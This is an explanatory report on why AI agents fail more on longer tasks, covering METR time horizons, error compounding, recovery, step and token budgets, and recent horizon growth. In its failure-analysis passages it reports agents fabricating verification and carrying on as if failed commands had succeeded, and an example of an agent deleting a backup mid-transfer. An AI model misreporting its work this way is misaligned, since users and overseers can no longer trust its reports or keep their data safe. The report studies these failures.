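Repeated attempts show that tasks of similar length for people differ a great deal in how hard they are for GPT-5. Of the tasks near its 50% horizon, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If these tasks had been equally hard, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

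Across agents, repeated attempts at the same task have the same result more often than expected. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the logistic curve were right and the attempts were independent, all of an agent's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time, since many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given agent. The actual figure was 83%.

It is less clear how much this spread in difficulty flattens the curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted a model that lets each task be harder or easier than its length suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it.

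Moss first argued that METR's published 80% horizons described typical tasks and were therefore about ten times too long. METR researchers replied under the post that their curve uses all the tasks at each length, easy and hard, so it is closer to the random-task measure. Moss accepted that METR was not measuring typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had overstated the spread by treating tasks with estimated human times like tasks that people had completed.

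Agents could still recover, becoming less likely to fail as they progress, even if the tasks also vary in difficulty. To separate the two effects, Zhao compares two attempts at a short task with one attempt at a task twice as long. If the failure rate is constant within a task, the chance of succeeding at a one-hour task twice should equal the chance of succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task, because the total risk is the same.

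If the failure rate falls during a task, the second hour of the long task is less risky than the first, so the long attempt should succeed more often than the pair. It should succeed less often if the failure rate rises. The comparison still works when tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths.

Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's two public sets of results and found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. In the older set, the results for all five of the strongest models suggested a rising rate. In the newer set, the results for nine of the ten strongest models suggested a rising rate in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test would be misleading if repeated attempts were not independent, for instance if a fault in the testing software affected several at once.

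The test also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is no riskier than a one-hour task. Zhao checked this kind of assumption with a short and a long chain of simple calculations that shared the same first 24 steps. The model Qwen3-8B got those steps right in 87% of attempts when they were the whole task, but in only 72% when another 24 steps followed. Long tasks can therefore be harder from the start, in which case the test would indicate a rising failure rate even if the risk stayed constant throughout each attempt.

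METR's results therefore don't show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task. Zhao's calculation chain is far simpler than METR's tasks, so it shows that the assumption can fail but not how badly it fails for software work. To settle the question, testers would need to record whether each attempt was still on course at fixed points in short and long tasks that begin the same way.

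### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The logistic, constant-rate and Weibull curves each use a single formula for tasks that take people anything from a second to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 analysis instead converts human time into difficulty for AI using a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces that join smoothly. The same curve applies to every model. It may bend anywhere, but difficulty can never fall as human time increases.

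The fuller version of the analysis also estimates a separate difficulty for each task, based on which models passed it and how often. This difficulty can lie above or below the curve. The statistical model accounts for similarities within families of tasks and for an agent's tendency to get the same result when it repeats a task, so six identical results don't count as six independent pieces of evidence.

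When plotted against the logarithm of the time humans take, the fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. An agent's success rate therefore changes little between a three-minute task and a 25-minute one, but falls much faster beyond half an hour. A logistic curve does not capture this change in slope.

To test the spline, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four of them and predicted the results for the fifth, repeating this for each group. The spline scored better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. When a curve is nearly flat around 50%, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. Some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's 95%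 confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two approaches gave nearly the same curves.

METR's original horizons still work well as a ranking of general ability. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the spline's own horizons did. The problem is in converting ability into human time, which makes horizon improvements look equal when they differ in difficulty.

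Differences between the tasks are a more plausible explanation for the flat stretch than a literal reading of the failure-rate curves. People often spend much of a 5- to 15-minute task getting oriented, so some of these tasks may contain little more problem-solving than a two-minute one. Read literally, the curves would mean that agents make many fatal errors in the first two minutes of a task, almost none in the next 28, and then start making them again.

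Part of the fall in success around one minute may come from a change in the kind of task rather than from length. Kwa and colleagues considered the logistic fit fairly good overall, but they noticed a sudden drop in success rates between tasks of less than a minute and longer ones. The shorter tasks are the single-step SWAA questions, while the longer ones usually take several steps.

The nearly straight part of the curve may not continue beyond 30 hours, where METR's original tasks end. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer tasks should follow the same line, and note that another stretch could be unusually flat or steep. A logistic fit would not reveal such a bend, because its shape is fixed before anyone looks at the results.

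## Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, more information to keep track of, and more time for an early mistake to cause damage. Longer tasks also tend to be harder in other ways. In one of METR's three-second tasks, the agent has to pick out which of four files is a shell script, while in one of its eight-hour tasks, it has to make a trading tool run 30 times faster. An agent might fail the second task even if the work took only ten minutes.

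Controlled experiments show that length alone can lower a model's success rate. They do not show how much of the drop in success on METR's longer tasks comes from length rather than other kinds of difficulty.

### Separating length from difficulty

Comparing different tasks, however many, cannot separate the two explanations. For example, *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as assistants that guide a simulated person through everyday tasks. The assistant sees what the person sees and gives instructions in words. A second model carries out the instructions, and software checks whether every object ends up where it should.

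The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 85% of the "decision" tasks, such as choosing the cheaper of two suppliers' quotes. It passed only 25% of the "planning" tasks, such as cooking for guests with different allergies in 30 minutes with one oven and one pan, and 20% of the "guidance" tasks, such as putting away 14 chemical bottles and clearing up broken glass.

The guidance and planning tasks are long, but length may not be why the models failed them. The cooking task also requires scheduling and knowledge of allergies, while choosing between two quotes requires neither. An assistant passes a task only if it meets every objective, so a task with more objectives is harder to pass even if the individual objectives are no harder. Fable 5.1 met 46% of the objectives in the average planning task, but met all of them in only a quarter of the tasks.

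To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to make a task longer without making any part of it harder. One way is to keep the task the same and put a long history of other interactions before it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes research that did this with web agents. Agents that succeeded 40% to 50% of the time on the short version of a task could fall below 10% when the long history was added, even though the information they needed was still in their context, the text a model can read at once.

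### Making short tasks longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in four fields: using websites, giving commands to an operating system, querying databases and controlling simulated robot arms. Their test, HORIZON, defines a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, and does not measure METR's time horizon. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for instance, takes at least eight actions from the first search to the checkout, so the task's length is eight even if an agent uses more.

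The researchers lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as permission checks in an operating-system task, or by joining several separate tasks into one. For the website and operating-system tasks, they started with tasks on which GPT-5-mini had scored 100% in a trial run. This ensured that the model could do the short versions, but it also made some decline in its success rate likely, because the model may have passed a few of them by luck.

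Success fell most steeply on the robot tasks:

| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second level | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third level | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

These are averages over three runs, which varied a lot, with standard deviations of up to 23 percentage points. The overall decline is still far too large to be due to chance.

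The drop in success is also too steep to come just from independent errors adding up. If a longer task were just several of the shortest tasks in a row, GPT-5-mini, with a 92.6% chance of success on each, would have to do about 12 of them before its success rate fell to 40.7%. Claude 4 Sonnet would have to do about 36 before its rate fell to 25.9%. But the robot tasks became nearly impossible after only a few added steps.

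Joining tasks creates requirements that the separate tasks did not have. In one failed plan, the robot arm picked up a cube and then moved to pick up a second without putting the first one down. This mistake is impossible in a task with a single cube. The researchers built the longer robot tasks from easy ones, but joining them added a new kind of difficulty as well as more steps.

The models also had to write the whole plan before the robot moved, so they could not see and correct their mistakes. Agents that read the result of each action have more opportunity to recover, so the robot results may overstate how much such agents' success rates fall on longer tasks.

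In the other three fields, success stayed fairly stable or fell slowly at first, and then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few extensions on website tasks, and later on operating-system and database tasks. Both models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, including the Claude Fable 5.1 model in InteractiveWorld. HORIZON does not show where the drop would come for these newer models.

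### What goes wrong in the longer tasks

Wang and colleagues also sorted HORIZON's failures into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | The user asks for changes to all files except their own, and the agent changes every file |
| False assumption | The agent queries a database column that does not exist |
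| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished transferring the data |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent adds a refurbished item to the cart, although the instruction to buy only new items is still in its context |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it |
| Memory limitation | Messages about who owns which files drop out of the agent's context |

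The researchers consider the last three categories to be mainly problems of long tasks. They had a language model assign the categories to 1,995 failed attempts. On a sample of 40, its labels agreed well with a human expert's, with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts agreed less with each other, with a kappa of 0.61.

Planning errors were the most common category, making up 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Memory limitations made up 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude's. Accumulated errors were almost absent, perhaps because one mistake can fit several categories. (One chart labels the same results as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the paper is not consistent about which models it describes.)

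Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. But their published breakdowns are by field and by model, not by task length. A bad plan can ruin a short task too, so the high share of planning errors does not show that length caused them.

### How a model's own errors lead to more errors

The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues is a cleaner test because every step requires the same operation. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the researchers give it one word, and it must look up the word's number and add it to the total. The model does not have to plan or know anything beyond the dictionary.

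The models in the main experiment had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its attempts. Larger models lasted for more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were just as good on the first turn.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so compounding alone, as in the pⁿ formula, does not explain the decline. The researchers scored each turn separately, so the fall was not just an old mistake carried forward. For example, if the total should be 40 but the model has 50, and the next word is worth −7, an answer of 43 counts as correct for that turn.

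Accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer, or because it was filling up with mistakes. To find out, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with ones they had written, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

Even when all the past answers were right, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so a longer context reduced accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further when more of the past answers were wrong. The researchers inserted the errors themselves and kept the number of turns the same, so this is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. They call this effect self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a series of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more probable.

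Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 if the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of wrong answers in it increased.

Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning before each answer removed the effect of past errors. In versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their reasoning first, accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every past answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that this training rewards correct results more than continuing the text. They also noticed that the models did not refer to their earlier answers when reasoning.

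That may be easier in this experiment than in real work. A model can ignore a wrong total and add up all the numbers again, but an agent that has already changed files or sent messages cannot always start over.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one turn. When the researchers gave all the words at once and required at least 80% accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six numbers without reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

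Telling a model to check its previous total was less effective. It helped Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but checking used so much text that they ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked better, but this works only because the latest total contains everything it needs from the earlier turns.

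A longer task can also lower a model's accuracy before it has made any mistakes. In Zhao's chain of calculations, Qwen3-8B got the same 24 steps right less often when another 24 followed them.

The effect of self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read labelled failures from three agent tests and estimated that between 20% and 48% looked like self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating a mistake. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it. To tell whether the first error caused the next, researchers would have to change the agent's history, as the running-total experiment did.

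### Lost information, unnoticed errors and failed recovery

An error does less damage if the agent notices and repairs it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues at Villanova University, a different group from the one behind HORIZON, had Claude read 95 failed attempts in full and identify the earliest mistake that led to each failure. The attempts came from systems in which several agents work together, mostly on questions that require research.

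In the 88 attempts from the larger of the two collections, the original mistake typically came 18% of the way through, and the agents continued for most of the attempt before the failure became visible. Across all 95 attempts, 42% of the original mistakes were wrong decisions by agents that had enough information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a check that no agent had done, and 11% came from misreading or dropping an observation.

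Agents can lose information when old messages no longer fit in the context, or when a summary leaves it out. A summary can also list something as "verified" when the original said "not checked". In this study, though, agents more often had the information they needed but did not use it.

In 68 of the 95 attempts, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the attempt ended. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A larger memory would not have helped in such cases.

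The web agents in the review by Albayaydh and colleagues also failed mainly because they lost track of the goal and repeated unproductive actions, and less often because they could not retrieve a fact. Wang and colleagues discuss a simulated vending-machine business in which attempts ran to more than 20 million tokens, and the agents' breakdowns did not coincide with their context windows filling up.

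Agents often failed to fix a problem even after it was noticed. An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 attempts. Agents responded to problems in 34 attempts, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the original error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false information that had caused the mistake, so the agent soon got stuck again. Returning the agent to a saved state from just before the mistake would have been enough to fix it in 35 attempts. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have made the same mistake again.

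The study found no successful recoveries largely because it included only failed attempts, which excluded any agent that repaired its only serious mistake and completed the task. Some agents in the sample did repair errors, but then failed because of others. Without successful attempts for comparison, the study cannot show that ignoring evidence makes failure more likely. It also did not compare shorter and longer versions of the same task, and many of the attempts were short, with a median of nine steps in one of the two main systems and 33 in the other.

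The labels are also uncertain because no human repeated the full analysis. People had already marked the "decisive" mistakes in the same 88 attempts, and the mistakes Claude identified were within one step of those 59% of the time.

Some failures had causes outside the agents. In 26 of 58 attempts by the system with longer runs, the model provider's content filter caused a crash that stopped the agents. This never happened in 126 attempts by the system with shorter runs. Such faults have more time to occur in a longer attempt, but the two systems also differed in other ways.

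A simple calculation shows why recovery matters more on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues imagine an agent with a 3% chance of making an error at each step. While the error remains, there is a 5% chance at each step that it becomes irreversible. They then compare an agent that never repairs its errors with one that has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step:

| Steps | Chance of avoiding irreversible failure without repair | With repair |
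|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 97% |
| 100 | 11% | 64% |

The ability to repair errors makes almost no difference over ten steps but a very large difference over a hundred. The probabilities are invented, but other values would give the same pattern. Two agents that look equally good on short tasks can differ greatly on long ones if only one can repair its errors.

Real agents may find recovery harder than this calculation assumes, because one failure often follows another. When GPT-4 edited code using the scaffold SWE-agent, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but after a failed edit the rate fell to 57.2%. Part of this gap probably exists because some edits are harder than others. Another study removed much of that problem by comparing the same model's repeated attempts at the same task. It found that after an agent made an unusual tool call, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more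 likely to be unusual too.

### Correcting every step

Success rates need not fall as tasks get longer if each error is corrected before the next step builds on it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

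In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five or six disks and almost never with many more. Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, solved it with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It used relatively small models that did not write out their reasoning first.

MAKER makes a separate request to the model for each move and includes only the information needed for that move, so the context stays short and does not fill up with old mistakes. It repeats each request until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes. It also discards answers with warning signs such as incorrect formatting, because a model that gets the format wrong is more likely to have got the move wrong too.

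Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If the winning answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right one wins is:

P = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With a model that is right 99% of the time, the lead required makes an enormous difference over 1,048,575 steps:

| Lead required | Chance of an error at each step | Chance of completing every step |
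|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 votes | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a slightly larger lead in the vote can therefore turn a task that would almost certainly fail into one that nearly always succeeds. This does not contradict the running-total experiment, because each request to the model is short. Sinha and colleagues also tried voting, with Gemma 3 12B, but it helped only slightly. Their model still had its earlier answers in its context, so past mistakes may have led many of the votes to the same wrong answer.

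The method needs a task that divides cleanly into small steps. In the Towers of Hanoi, the positions of the disks contain everything that matters about the earlier moves, and a program can easily check whether two proposed moves are the same. The right answer must also be the most common one at every step. If the model were right only 40% of the time and always gave the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a four-vote lead would reduce its success on that step to 16%. Asking again doesn't help if the model misunderstands the task the same way each time.

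Most software work does not divide into steps this way. A programmer fixing a bug may not know at the start which files to change, and editing one file can change what the others need. Two correct fixes can also look completely different, so counting identical answers may not identify a winner. Deciding what the steps should be is often a large part of the job, and voting on each step cannot fix a bad plan. Meyerson and colleagues took the steps as given, and they regard how best to divide a task automatically as an open question.

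## Does a larger token budget let agents finish longer tasks?

An agent can also fail a task because it reaches the testers' limit on tokens or steps, which happens most often on long tasks. Its success rate can then seem to drop sharply beyond a certain task length, even if it would have finished those tasks with a larger budget.

### A step limit that hid many successes

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 long tasks on the live internet, many adapted from people's browsing histories. In one, the agent must find ten knee surgeons in New York whose profile pages mention certain operations, keep each page open in its own tab, and enter the details in a spreadsheet. A language model checks about six requirements per task, and the agent succeeds only if it meets them all. On a sample of 120 attempts, the model's verdicts matched human ones 93% of the time.

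Agents could take at most 100 steps. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. Harder tasks generally involved more steps and more websites, so success seemed to fall steeply as tasks got longer.

But Opus had hit the step limit on 39% of the tasks. When the researchers allowed 200 steps, its overall success rate kept rising:

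| Steps allowed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44.5% |
| 120 | 50.5% |
| 150 | 59.5% |
| 180 | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |

On a subset of 76 hard tasks, the success rate rose from about 10% to 64.5% when the step limit was raised. More than half of the gap between easy and hard tasks therefore came from the step limit. The longer runs showed no sign of a plateau, although the 100-step results had seemed to taper off after about 80 steps. The last 20 steps added 9.5 percentage points, more than any earlier 20-step interval in the table.

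Opus still hit the limit in 14.5% of the 200-step runs. Jang and colleagues calculate that even if all of those runs had eventually succeeded, the success rate would have been 86%, so about 14% of the tasks failed for other reasons. In one of these failures, the agent opened seven or eight pages about clinical trials, then switched to fetching the data with a script and never filled in the required document.

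An agent that hits the step limit may have failed for another reason. While planning a weekend in New York, Opus spent 140 of its 200 steps comparing hotel prices and ran out before writing the summary the user had asked for.

Extra steps did not help a much weaker model, Qwen 3.5-9B. It had completed one of the 76 hard tasks by step 100 and no others by step 200. It reached the limit in only 10.5% of its runs, and often switched between tabs without getting closer to the goal.

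### Longer tasks need more tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has estimated how many tokens agents need for tasks of different lengths. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security exercises. For each task, the researchers found the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, whichever agent made it, and compared that number with the human completion time. The relationship was roughly a power law:

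tokens needed = a × tᵇ

- **t** is the human completion time.
- **a** is a constant that sets the overall level.
- **b** is the exponent, which AISI puts at roughly 0.7 to 1.0.

Doubling the length of a task doubles the tokens needed if the exponent is 1, and multiplies them by about 1.6 if it is 0.7. AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week.

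If a one-hour task needs one million tokens, an eight-hour task needs between 4.3 and 8 million. With a budget of 2.5 million, an agent would run out on typical tasks longer than about 2.5 to 3.7 hours, however capable it is. Tasks of the same length vary widely in the tokens they need, so the success rate would decline over a range of lengths instead of dropping to zero at one point. This decline could look much like the curves METR fits, and nobody could tell from the success rates alone that the budget caused it.

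In AISI's rule of thumb, token use rises faster with task length than its exponent allows. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so with an exponent of 1 or less, a week-long task should need at most 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. If the one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, the week-long task should take at most 12 million, not the billions in the rule of thumb. A week is also longer than any of the METR tasks available at the time.

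The exponent is uncertain too, and AISI describes the full analysis as forthcoming. Using the success with the fewest tokens for each task may make the curve too steep. Many agents can do the short tasks, so the lowest token count among their successes is likely to be very low, while a long task may have only a few successes.

Agents need so many tokens partly because they process the same text repeatedly. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long software projects, models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens. Most of the rest were instructions and earlier results that the scaffold resent to the model every turn.

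If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the scaffold resends everything, ten turns use 55,000 tokens in total, while 100 turns use about five million. Scaffolds can limit this growth by replacing old messages with a summary. In SWE-Marathon, the choice of scaffold could change a model's token use by about a factor of ten, so the number of tokens needed for an hour-long task depends on the scaffold as well as the task and the model.

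Agents can spend more on longer tasks without becoming more expensive compared with people. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more because the task is larger from spending more relative to what a person would cost. If token use is proportional to the time a person would need, the number of tokens per hour of human work stays the same. If token use grows with that time raised to the power of 0.7, an eight-hour task needs only 4.3 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

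### What larger budgets changed on five tests

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports what happened when AISI raised the token budget on several well-known tests. AISI ran six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) in the same simple scaffold, which summarised older messages when the context grew long.

Agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the scaffold stopped them if they kept submitting the same one. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five of the ten attempts, the scaffold showed the agent after each submission whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

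| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
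| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The average gains are measured from the top of the usual range of token budgets. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget, to adjust for how far the budget rose. TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because it covers only the increase from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. All six models were still improving on it at the largest budget. AISI's July post gives a gain of about 25% on the two software tests, but that figure starts from a budget of only one million tokens.

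The FrontierMath gain is less certain because the researchers used only 12 problems, so a rise of 11.7 percentage points means solving one or two more. The gain also varied greatly between models.

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence about long tasks, because agents answered the questions without tools and much of their improvement came from submitting more answers. They needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the benefit. The researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was correct, even when the agent had no way of knowing which one was correct.

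Newer models generally reached higher success rates at the largest budgets, except on HealthBench. They also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in budget on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but hardly at all on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, plateaued at smaller budgets than the others. Six models are too few to establish a precise trend, but testing at a small fixed budget can clearly understate the difference between old and new models.

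The newer models did better mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They also used fewer tokens on some tests, but this improvement was less widespread. For capture-the-flag tasks, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' 80% horizon from about two hours to 14 hours.

An agent's success rate across a whole test often rises by about the same number of percentage points each time its token budget doubles. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that successful attempts at the same task tend to use similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success on that task rises steeply around that number and changes little elsewhere. The average rises smoothly because different tasks need different numbers of tokens. A larger budget therefore mostly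 lets agents finish additional tasks, rather than slightly raising their chance of success on every task.

Under this pattern, each further gain takes more tokens than the last. If every tenfold increase adds ten percentage points, an agent that starts at one million tokens per attempt needs nine million more for the first ten points and another 90 million for the next ten. METR lists this as one of two common patterns, the other being a power law, but notes that there may be no consistent relationship.

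### Where extra budget stopped helping

On HealthBench, all six models plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that agents gain most from extra tokens when they can check their own work. An agent writing software can run its code, read the error message and try again, but an agent giving medical advice can't test its advice this way.

The explanation is plausible, but the results only partly support it. Even when the scaffold reported the score after every HealthBench answer, the larger budget added only half a point. That feedback may have been too vague to help, since it did not show which of the doctors' criteria the answer had missed. Agents also gained more on Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools, than on SWE-Bench Pro, where they could run code. But SWE-Bench Pro's usual budget was already large, so agents may have made most of their gains within that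 budget.

McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the models may lack the necessary medical knowledge, the automatic judge may not recognise better answers, or the scaffold may suit the test poorly. At least 99.5% of HealthBench attempts ended because the agent kept repeating an answer, so most of the 10-million-token budget went unused. The plateau shows that these agents ran out of new answers in this scaffold, but it does not rule out that other agents could use a larger budget.

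Agents can also split the same budget across several separate attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues divided it among ten attempts and counted the best one, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. The rate rose by only about three percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, and by six on TerminalBench. Separate attempts also require a way to recognise the best answer.

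With a very large token budget, several shorter coding sessions may do better than one long one. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents at first improved faster than they would have through repeated fresh attempts, but eventually fell behind.

The published curves cannot show whether working longer makes an answer worse, because they count a task as solved from the first correct submission onwards, even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where agents found a good answer and then abandoned it. A curve based on the best submission therefore overstates the success rate for a user who receives only the final answer.

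Some studies find that attempts using more tokens succeed less often. In SWE-Marathon, the 20% of attempts that used the fewest tokens on each task passed 11.3% of the time, while the 20% that used the most passed 8.3%. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that a typical model's failed attempts took about twice as many rounds as its successful ones. Neither result shows that a larger budget does harm because, as with action counts, an agent that succeeds can stop, while one that is stuck may keep using tokens.

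### Publishing success against budget

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish success rates over a range of budgets instead of a single score. Of the 61 published sources they examined for the tests they used, 42 did not report a token budget and 57 did not report a limit on turns. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a low-scoring agent was unable to do the tasks or ran out of budget. Opus 4.6's scores of 44.5% and 76.5% in Odysseys are both correct, but interpreting either one requires knowing the number of steps allowed.

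A curve also shows whether success was still rising when the test ended. If it was, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent could achieve. To compare models fairly, testers need to give them the same range of budgets and the same rules about feedback and repeated submissions. For long tasks, *SkillHorizon* (2026) instead sets each task's limit on tool use according to how much a reference solution needed.

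The main objection is cost. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a full evaluation that could use almost 27 billion tokens, with five attempts at each of 107 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. Web tasks can be much cheaper. An Odysseys attempt with Opus 4.6 costs about $2.50 and takes 30 minutes at 100 steps, so one attempt at all 200 tasks costs about $500. Repeating every task with more steps and more models multiplies that cost.

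After running the long attempts, testers can plot success rates for smaller budgets at almost no extra cost by checking which attempts had already succeeded within each budget. But an agent that knew it had only a small budget might work differently, so the curve may understate what it could do with less. *OpenRUA* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, cautions that its curves show when the recorded attempts succeeded, not how agents would perform if told to work within each limit.

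Short runs can replace some long ones. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 attempts, each cut off at one million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, using less than 0.1% of the tokens in the full evaluation. But newer models also solved new tasks, and it was hard to predict which ones from limited data. Short runs can therefore help rank models without showing everything a new model could do with 50 million tokens.

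A high success rate may also have little practical value if each success costs more than the work is worth. METR discusses adjusting scores by subtracting the cost from the value of the result. Token counts alone are not enough to calculate this. In OpenRUA, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token of the models compared, but not the lowest cost per successful task.

A small fixed budget is still useful for tracking progress. AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating cyber time horizons so that it could compare results over time, but it acknowledged that the limit understated what the best models could do.

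## Do newer models keep managing longer tasks?

The best public models' 50% horizon grew from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, and METR has seen no sign of a plateau. The pace of growth is less certain, partly because the best models began passing most of the tasks in METR's older test sets.

### From one hour to 27

The figures below come from Time Horizon 1.1, METR's revised set of 228 tasks. METR published the first five figures in January 2026, and the last comes from Cotra.

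| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
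| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h |

People often quote a shorter horizon for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes, which METR measured on its original tasks. Only the Opus 4.6 figure includes the March 2026 correction to the curve fitting. That correction shortened recent models' horizons, so the table probably understates the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

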